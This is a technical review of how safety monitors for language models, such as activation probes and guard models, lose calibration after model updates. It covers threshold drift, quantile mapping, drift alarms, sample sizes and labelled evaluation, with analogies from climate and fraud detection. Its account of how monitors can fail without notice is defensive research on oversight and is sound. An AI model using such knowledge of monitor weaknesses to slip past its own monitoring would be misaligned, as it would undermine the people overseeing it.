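Suppose a probe has a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A raw threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a training set that is half harmful, the feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the standardised threshold is 0.94. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 1.02. Restandardising the feature with these values to recalibrate the monitor lowers the raw threshold to 0.98, which raises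 the false positive rate from 1% to 16% even though the model has not changed.

Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study in which a frozen probe at its old threshold caught fewer harmful prompts on compressed models. A related correction, re-centring the probe's inputs on the compressed model's averages, recovered most of the lost detection at the layers the study focused on.

**Realignment.** The operator runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new model's internal numbers to the old model's, and applies it before the probe. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map. A ridge regression, which can combine the numbers in any linear way, left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine first-phase tests. A Procrustes map, which can only shift, rotate and reflect the numbers, missed by that much in six. In the second phase, the ridge regression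 missed by that much in nine tests and the Procrustes map in four.

The AUC was already high before the repair and stayed high throughout. The regression may have done poorly because regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, as they did for rainfall, which would squeeze the scores together. The researchers tested this explanation and got mixed results.

### Noticing the change without labels

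An operator first has to find out that the false-positive rate has moved. Shire and Kim built a check on the same two properties of the stored harmless scores. It treats the scores as normally distributed and compares the share above the threshold T after the update with the share before:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If an update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. The check raises an alarm when the ratio of the new rate to the old rate is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

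The researchers compared it with four alternatives on 156 combinations of test and layer from the first phase. One is an AUC rule that raises an alarm if the AUC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, based on criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Another counts how many stored prompts reach the threshold.

| Check | Alarms when the rate had doubled or halved | No alarm when it had not |
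|---|---|---|
| AUC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | Above 89.8% |

The AUC rule missed almost everything because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm over almost half of the harmless changes because it responds to any difference between two sets of scores, including differences far below the threshold that change no decisions.

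Leong had the same problem with live traffic. To set the limit for the drift alarm described in the previous section, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through the system, recorded the largest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. The limit therefore depends on how much scores vary among those particular prompts.

Leong then assembled a more varied set of 3,768 harmless prompts from a safety benchmark, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and longer chats. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Every prompt in the set scored 0.5 or less, so the classifier would have passed them all. The alarm went off because each kind of text has its own typical scores. Creative writing contributed most. Leong had left out the 62% of creative prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, but the rest still had unusual scores. Resetting the limit on a representative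 sample lowered the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test on only one classifier.

The alarm is also insensitive to small changes. In Leong's simulations, about 20% of the stream had to come from the shifted distribution before the alarm caught the change at least 80% of the time. A cumulative-sum alarm, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, since it was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another. Either alarm would be a poor trigger for automatic remapping, because a temporary rise in prompts from novelists could move the threshold of a monitor that still works.

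### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A probe's false-positive rate can change little on one kind of harmless prompt and a lot on another. Shire and Kim also ran their probes on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which sound dangerous but aren't. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, false positives rose by about 17% on the ordinary test prompts and by 118% on the XSTest ones. After the worst Mistral update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48% of the XSTest safe prompts, up from 5%.

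Corrected scores and thresholds depend on trustworthy reference data. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that resetting a threshold on harmless inputs restored the false-positive rate only if those inputs came from the population on which the operator had originally validated the threshold.

### When an update changes the ranking

The AUC barely changed in Shire and Kim's 18 tests, which makes threshold repairs look better than they would after some other updates. Duan froze probes for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and private information, and applied them to two models after 12 kinds of update. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

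Duan also measured detection at a fixed 1% false-positive rate, which is the detection rate a monitor would have if its threshold were reset perfectly. For the harmfulness probes, detection fell by a median of ten percentage points across all updates. No increasing map of the scores can recover that loss.

Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models regained most of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still there. Realignment without labels also repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The success criterion was fairly lenient, since Shire and Kim report that a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Their own realignment results suggest that an operator who realigns a probe should then measure the false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

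Probes can also be built to depend less on one model's internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) does this by describing each input by its relation to a set of anchor examples. These probes kept more of their performance after model updates than standard probes did, and some worked on separately trained models. Occasionally, the probes failed on a new model even though it still contained the information they needed.

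The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6% with the general data and 21% with PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two safety sets. Safety training moved the model's internal states for harmless prompts slightly towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. After 100 steps, the worst rate was lower, at about 10%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The AUC changed much less than in Duan's fine-tuning tests, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

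### Guard models and their probabilities

Early research on recalibrating language-model monitors focused on their probabilities rather than their thresholds. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most were overconfident across the 12 benchmarks, and many gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. Even WildGuard, the best model for prompts, had an average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 14.4%.

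None of the three corrections tested on guard models worked everywhere. Temperature scaling, fitted on one benchmark and applied to the others, usually helped a little. Contextual calibration, which adjusts for the guard's answer to an empty prompt, helped most models when they classified prompts but often made them worse when they classified responses.

Batch calibration is the closest of the three to quantile mapping, because it uses a batch of unlabelled cases. It divides the probability of each label by that label's average over the batch, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the average probability of "unsafe" is 90%, a prompt with a 90% probability ends up at 50%. That makes sense if the guard's bias caused the high average, but not if most of the prompts are harmful. On the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, batch calibration raised WildGuard's error from 6.3% to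 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the share of harmful cases explain its poor results, and quantile mapping fails for the same reason during a surge.

Later work shows more clearly that better calibration need not change a monitor's decisions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items and OLMo-2-7B still missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo had the highest miss rate of the six, although its calibration error before correction was almost the lowest.

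Dedicated guards gave fewer false alarms in Hu's tests, but two of the four missed more than a third of harmful items. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers tested in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of a guard built on a different kind of model.

Guards that reason before they answer can be harder to recalibrate because nearly all their scores may be at the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Tied scores cause the same problem here as dry days do in rainfall data. If 3% of harmless prompts share the top score, no threshold can flag just 1% of them, with or without quantile mapping.

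## How much data does it take to fit the mapping and to check it?

To keep the false-positive rate within 25% of a 0.1% target, an operator needs scores from about 64,000 harmless cases. Checking whether the monitor still detects harm also requires harmful cases, which are much harder to collect. If one output in a thousand is harmful, finding 100 harmful ones means labelling about 100,000 random outputs. Sampling by score band can cut the number of labels by more than half, but harmful outputs with very low scores remain hard to find.

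### Few scores near the threshold

A strict threshold depends on the few highest harmless scores in a sample. With 1,000 harmless scores and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, only the highest score should reach the threshold. Another 1,000 harmless cases would have a different highest score and so give a different threshold.

Suppose a threshold has a true false-positive rate p, and an operator counts how many of n harmless cases reach it. The measured rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the truth. For small p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, so the margin is about 2√(p/n). If the operator wants that margin to be a fraction r of p, then

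2√(p/n) = rp, which gives n = 4 / (r²p)

Konstantin Berlin derives this rule in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 25%, the rule gives n = 4 / (0.0625 × 0.001) = 64,000, and the true rate will usually lie between 0.075% and 0.125%.

| Target false-positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
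| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 40 million |
| Harmless cases above the threshold | 16 | 64 | 400 |

The last row is the same for every target because precision depends on how many harmless cases lie above the threshold. The breast-screening researchers could use just a few hundred women because their model flagged almost a fifth of all images. Shire and Kim set a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts, which leaves about ten above it. Their repaired rates were very close to 1%, probably because they averaged over many random splits. An operator who sets such a threshold once can expect a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

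Quantile mapping adds a second source of error if the two score distributions come from different cases, because the old threshold's rank is then uncertain too. With two independent samples of equal size, each needs twice as many cases, or 128,000 in the example. Scoring the same cases before and after an update avoids most of this error. If the update keeps the cases in the same order, the new threshold falls between the same two cases as the old one.

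The sample must also be free of harmful outputs. Suppose an operator assumes that a sample of ordinary traffic is all harmless, but 0.1% of it is harmful. The operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the sample. If 80% of the harmful outputs score above that threshold, they account for 0.08 of the 0.1 percentage points flagged. The real false-positive rate is then only 0.02%, a fifth of the target, and the monitor misses harmful outputs that a correctly set threshold would catch.

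A better formula for the curve can't make up for a small sample. With 50,000 harmless cases and a target of 0.1%, about 50 scores lie above the threshold. Berlin applies a standard correction for a slight bias in the rates assigned to sorted scores. This correction changes the rate by about 0.6%, while sampling error is about 28%.

### Fixing the false-positive rate at every score

Berlin's method uses harmless cases only. Each time a security team retrains its detector, it goes through these steps:

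1. Score a large set of harmless cases with the new version.
2. Sort the scores and give each one the false-positive rate that a threshold at that score would produce. In a set of 100,000, the 100th highest score gets a rate of about 0.1%.
3. Join these points into a curve, so that every false-positive rate has a raw score.
4. Look up the calibrated score for each rate in a fixed table, which never changes between versions.
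5. Combine the curve and the table into one increasing map from raw scores to calibrated scores, and deploy that map with the detector.

| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Between these values, the calibrated score is linear in the logarithm of the rate, so a rate of 0.03% gives a score of about 0.60. The map takes up less than 200 kilobytes, even when fitted on ten million cases.

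This is quantile mapping with an artificial target distribution. Harmless scores follow that distribution after every release, so a customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can expect to block one harmless case in a thousand. Each version maps directly to the fixed distribution instead of to the previous version, so small errors don't build up from one release to the next.

Berlin tested the method on 284,807 European card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A simple detector was trained on 30% of all the transactions. The mapping was fitted on 59,706 of the remaining harmless transactions and tested on another 139,315. The last column of the table applies the sample-size rule to the fitting set.

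| Target rate | Fitting cases above the threshold | Rate on test cases | Relative error | Margin expected from the fitting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,970 | 10.053% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1% | 597 | 1.023% | 2.2% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 0.0093% | 7.2% | 82% |

The errors at the two strictest levels are smaller than such a sample can reliably produce, so another random split would probably give larger ones. At the 0.01% level, the result is based on 13 false alarms among the test cases, and Berlin gives an exact 95% interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The test supports the method down to about 0.1% but can't confirm much precision below that.

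The detector caught 83% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The mapping did not contribute to the 83%, because it used no fraudulent transactions. If the detector had given fraud the same scores as ordinary purchases, a calibrated score of 0.5 would still have meant a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the detector would have caught only 0.1% of fraud.

Berlin deliberately separates controlling false alarms from measuring detection, because harmless traffic is plentiful and changes slowly, while attacks are few and attackers keep changing them. A team can therefore control false alarms with the data it has, then decide whether to release a new version by comparing the versions' detection rates at the same false-positive rate. The team loses control of false alarms if harmless users change their behaviour, because the false-positive rate at every threshold then changes.

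### Values beyond the calibration data

Every map will eventually be given a score higher than any in its fitting set, or its users will need a stricter threshold than the set can support. Climate researchers have the same problem with record rainfall. Some apply the correction for the highest value in the fitting set to everything above it. Others extend the map in a straight line or fit a theoretical curve to the tail.

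Berg and colleagues found that a map can correct extremes well in its calibration period and badly outside it. They fitted the map on 1971–2000, used it to correct 67 climate simulations for Scandinavia, and looked at the wettest day of each year. The correction brought the simulated maxima close to the observed ones within those 30 years but had almost no visible effect before or after, so the series jumped at both ends of the period. Comparing the future with the calibration years would therefore exaggerate the increase in precipitation on the wettest days by almost 3 mm, which is about twice the increase that the uncorrected simulations showed for mid-century.

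The map used a flexible curve up to the highest calibration values and a straight line beyond them, so different methods corrected the extremes in different periods. Berg and colleagues avoided this by leaving the top 1% or 5% of values out of the fit, so that the straight line corrected the extremes in every period. They chose its slope with the Theil–Sen method, which limits the influence of outliers by taking the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Leaving out 5% made annual rainfall too low, because the wettest days contribute so much of it. Leaving out 1% worked about as well for the extremes and distorted the annual total less.

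The jumps showed up only when the researchers averaged over all the simulations and the whole land area. At a single location, natural variation hid them. An operator who checks a monitor's strictest threshold on a few thousand cases could miss a similar fault.

Sagna and colleagues compared three rules for West African rainfall above the 99th percentile. They fitted each map on one rainy season and tested it on another, using rainfall estimates from ERA5.

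| Rule above the 99th percentile | Root-mean-square error (mm a day) | 99th percentile relative to observed | CSI at 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 10.72 | 0.81 | 0.110 |
| Multiply by a constant ratio | 17.54 | 1.39 | 0.106 |
| Add a constant difference | 12.90 | 1.18 | 0.115 |
| Cap at the observed 99th percentile | 11.70 | 1.03 | 0.114 |

The constant ratio did worst, probably because it multiplies the largest values by a number estimated from very few cases. When the researchers fitted it up to the maximum, the error rose to 19.19 mm. The cap avoids such large errors but loses the most extreme events. In the final test, the capped U-Net predicted rain above 100 mm only 74% as often as the satellites recorded it.

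A fitted tail curve can use all the high values at once. Kim, Kwon and Han (2018), in *Exploring the Long-Term Reanalysis of Precipitation and the Contribution of Bias Correction*, used a gamma distribution for ordinary rain in South Korea and a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extremes, for the top 1%. At 48 rain gauges, this cut the error on extreme rainfall from 27.3 mm with a gamma distribution alone to 16.9 mm. But this comparison used data from the same gauges as the fit. When Kim and colleagues left out each gauge in turn and estimated its curve from the others, the Pareto tail's advantage in Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency shrank from 0.15 (0.91 versus 0.76) to 0.04 (0.78 versus 0.74). They also had too few extremes to fit a separate tail for each month.

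For a monitor, each choice has a different risk:

| Rule beyond the fitted range | Risk for a monitor |
|---|---|
| Cap | All the highest scores tie, and a threshold above the cap flags nothing |
| Constant difference or ratio | A few unusual harmless cases determine the correction for every high score |
| Straight line | The slope may rest on very few scores; Berlin's method uses only the two most extreme points |
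| Fitted tail | A slightly wrong shape can multiply the false-positive rate |

The last risk is easy to underestimate. Above a high value u, the generalized Pareto curve gives the share of scores that exceed u by more than y as

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. As ξ approaches 0, the share becomes exp(−y/σ). Suppose 1% of harmless scores exceed u, and an operator wants a false-positive rate of 0.01%. With ξ = 0, the threshold should be 4.6σ above u. If the true value of ξ is 0.1, that threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.023%, more than twice the target. The sample may contain too few extreme scores to tell the two shapes apart.

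*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits this curve to calibration scores to set limits beyond the range of the data. Because the estimated quantile can be too low, it uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. To keep the overall error rate at α, it can allow α/2 for new scores above the quantile and α/2 for the chance that the interval misses the quantile. A monitor with this threshold would raise fewer false alarms than its target allows, but it would also catch less. For rates below the range of the data, Berlin advises collecting more harmless cases.

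### Why a good match is not evidence of detection

Quantile mapping makes the mapped scores follow the reference distribution, so they would match it just as well if the monitor had started to score outputs at random. Testing the map on new harmless cases, as Berlin did, gives evidence about the false-positive rate but not about detection.

A comparison of distributions on held-out data can mislead as well. Maraun and Shepherd, in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, showed that a typical cross-validation can't identify improper uses of bias correction. Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, explain why. Let x be the simulated mean and y the observed mean, in a calibration period and a later validation period. The correction subtracts the calibration bias, x_cal − y_cal, from the later simulation.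 The bias that remains is

x_val − (x_cal − y_cal) − y_val = (x_val − x_cal) − (y_val − y_cal)

The right-hand side is the simulated change minus the observed change. It does not depend on the size of the original error or on whether the simulation represents the place. Climate simulations do not follow the weather of particular years, so over a few decades the two changes differ largely by chance.

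Maraun and Widmann demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd correction, mapping simulated summer rainfall from around Maputo in Mozambique onto observed rainfall in the forests at the border of Norway and Finland. They used 1956–1980 for calibration and 1981–2005 for validation. The correction passed validation because the simulated and observed trends happened to be similar. A sensible correction for Bodø in northern Norway failed because simulated rain increased while observed rain decreased. Swapping the two periods and averaging the results doesn't help, because the swap reverses the sign of the remaining bias and the average is always zero when the periods are equally long.

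They don't object to cross-validation of weather forecasts, where each forecast has an outcome to compare it with. Each of a monitor's scores also belongs to a particular output, so a held-out test works if it uses the outputs' labels. A test that compares only score distributions can go wrong in the same two ways. If an operator fits a map on one week of traffic and checks it on the next, a monitor with random scores will pass because its score distribution is the same every week, while a good monitor will fail if harmful outputs surge in the second week.

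### A test with labelled outputs

A sound test uses outputs sampled from deployment after the change, either at random or with known probabilities. The people who label them shouldn't see the monitor's scores. Old benchmark cases can show that an update broke something, but they can't show how much of today's harm the monitor catches. As the intrusion-detection results showed, accuracy estimates made without labels can't replace this test.

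The operator then compares detection by the mapped and unmapped monitors at an equal false-positive rate, for the reasons given in the second section. When harm is rare, matching the flag rate instead works almost as well and needs no labels. If the mapped monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, the operator sets the unmapped monitor's threshold so that it also flags 1,000. The comparison is mainly useful for separate group maps or a retrained monitor, since a single increasing map can't change the result.

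A percentage alone doesn't show how much data it is based on, so the results should include counts and confidence intervals. The table gives exact 95% intervals for a monitor that catches 70% of the harmful outputs in a sample.

| Harmful outputs caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

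An operator with 100 harmful cases spread evenly over five products has 20 for each, too few to tell whether one product's map works better than another's.

Testing both versions on the same outputs makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases where they disagree matter. Suppose that among 100 harmful outputs, the mapped version catches 12 that the unmapped version misses, and misses 5 that the unmapped version catches. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the test would need more cases to show an improvement.

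### Finding enough harmful outputs

At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 outputs contains about 100 harmful ones. At one minute per output, labelling the whole sample takes nearly 1,700 hours. Reading only the flagged outputs is much faster but measures only precision, because any harmful outputs the monitor missed are among the unflagged ones.

Social media companies have the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, without defining it. If one post in a thousand broke the rules, a system that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue for reporting precision and recall (the detection rate) instead. They found that estimating recall from randomly chosen posts can require a very large number of labels.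 Their method resembles Pinterest's sampling. They divide posts into bands by a classifier's score, label a random sample from each band and weight the results. A poor classifier increases the number of labels needed but doesn't bias the estimate.

The next table applies this to the monitor from the section on base rates, which catches 80% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. It scores a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The scores for harmful and harmless outputs are each normally distributed, with equal spread.

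| Score band | Outputs | Harmful | Labels | Harmful outputs found, on average | Outputs represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,790 | 800 | 3,900 | 289 | 2.8 |
| Next 9% | 90,080 | 170 | 15,600 | 29 | 5.8 |
| Lowest 90% | 899,130 | 30 | 19,500 | 0.65 | 46 |

The operator multiplies the number of harmful outputs found in each band by the weight in the last column to estimate how many there are in all, then divides the estimated number flagged by that total. Skipping the weights would give a detection rate of 91% instead of 80%, because the sample contains a larger share of flagged outputs than the full set does. With the weights, these 39,000 labels give a standard error of four percentage points, the same as labeling 100,000 outputs chosen at random.

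The saving is limited because the detection rate depends on the misses as well as the 289 harmful outputs in the top band. Those 289 are easy to find, but the misses are scattered among almost a million unflagged outputs. Finding one harmful output in the lowest band adds 46 to the estimated total and lowers the estimated detection rate by about four points.

A second detector that makes different mistakes can help more. Suppose it picks out 10,000 unflagged outputs that contain 180 of the 200 misses. With these as the middle band, about 17,000 labels would be enough.

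In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) also favour the riskiest cases within each band. They estimated classifiers' overall error rates and compared the squared error of their estimates with that of random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, an estimate from 100 labels chosen their way was about as accurate as one from 900 random labels. The gains were smaller on a breast-cancer data set (1.65 times) and on credit defaults (1.42 times). On another set of digits, favouring risky cases without bands gave a larger gain, 3.4 times compared with 2.2. These gains are for estimating the overall error rate and could be quite different for a monitor's detection rate.

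Researchers don't agree on the best design. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) considers bands less effective than importance sampling, which gives each case its own probability of selection. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that few methods are designed for rare categories with a very small labeling budget, and that many need hundreds of labels before they help.

### Scores for very rare events

Ordinary measures become hard to compare as events get rarer. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, studied six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the rainfall threshold, the detection rate and the false-positive rate both fell towards zero. They proposed an index that compares how fast the two shrink:

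EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

H is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. The extremal dependence index (EDI) is 0 for random forecasts and approaches 1 for very good ones. It doesn't depend directly on the base rate. A version called SEDI adds terms that make the index symmetric between events and non-events.

Ferro and Stephenson insist on recalibrating forecasts before calculating either index, so that the number of predicted events equals the number observed. Here quantile mapping is a step in evaluation that removes differences in how often forecasters issue warnings, so that the index measures skill.

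Without that step, the index changes with the threshold. For the monitor in the second section, whose harmful scores average 2, EDI is 0.55 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 0.65 at 1% and 0.74 at 5%, although the ROC curve doesn't change. The U-Net's EDI for West African rain above 20 mm rises from 0.56 before mapping to 0.59 after. Lowering the threshold on a fixed ROC curve of the same kind would raise it to about 0.60, so the increase is not evidence of better skill.

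Many monitors flag ten or more outputs for each harmful one, so they don't meet Ferro and Stephenson's condition. Operators can instead compare these monitors' detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. EDI would rank the monitors in the same order, because it rises with the detection rate when the false-positive rate is fixed.
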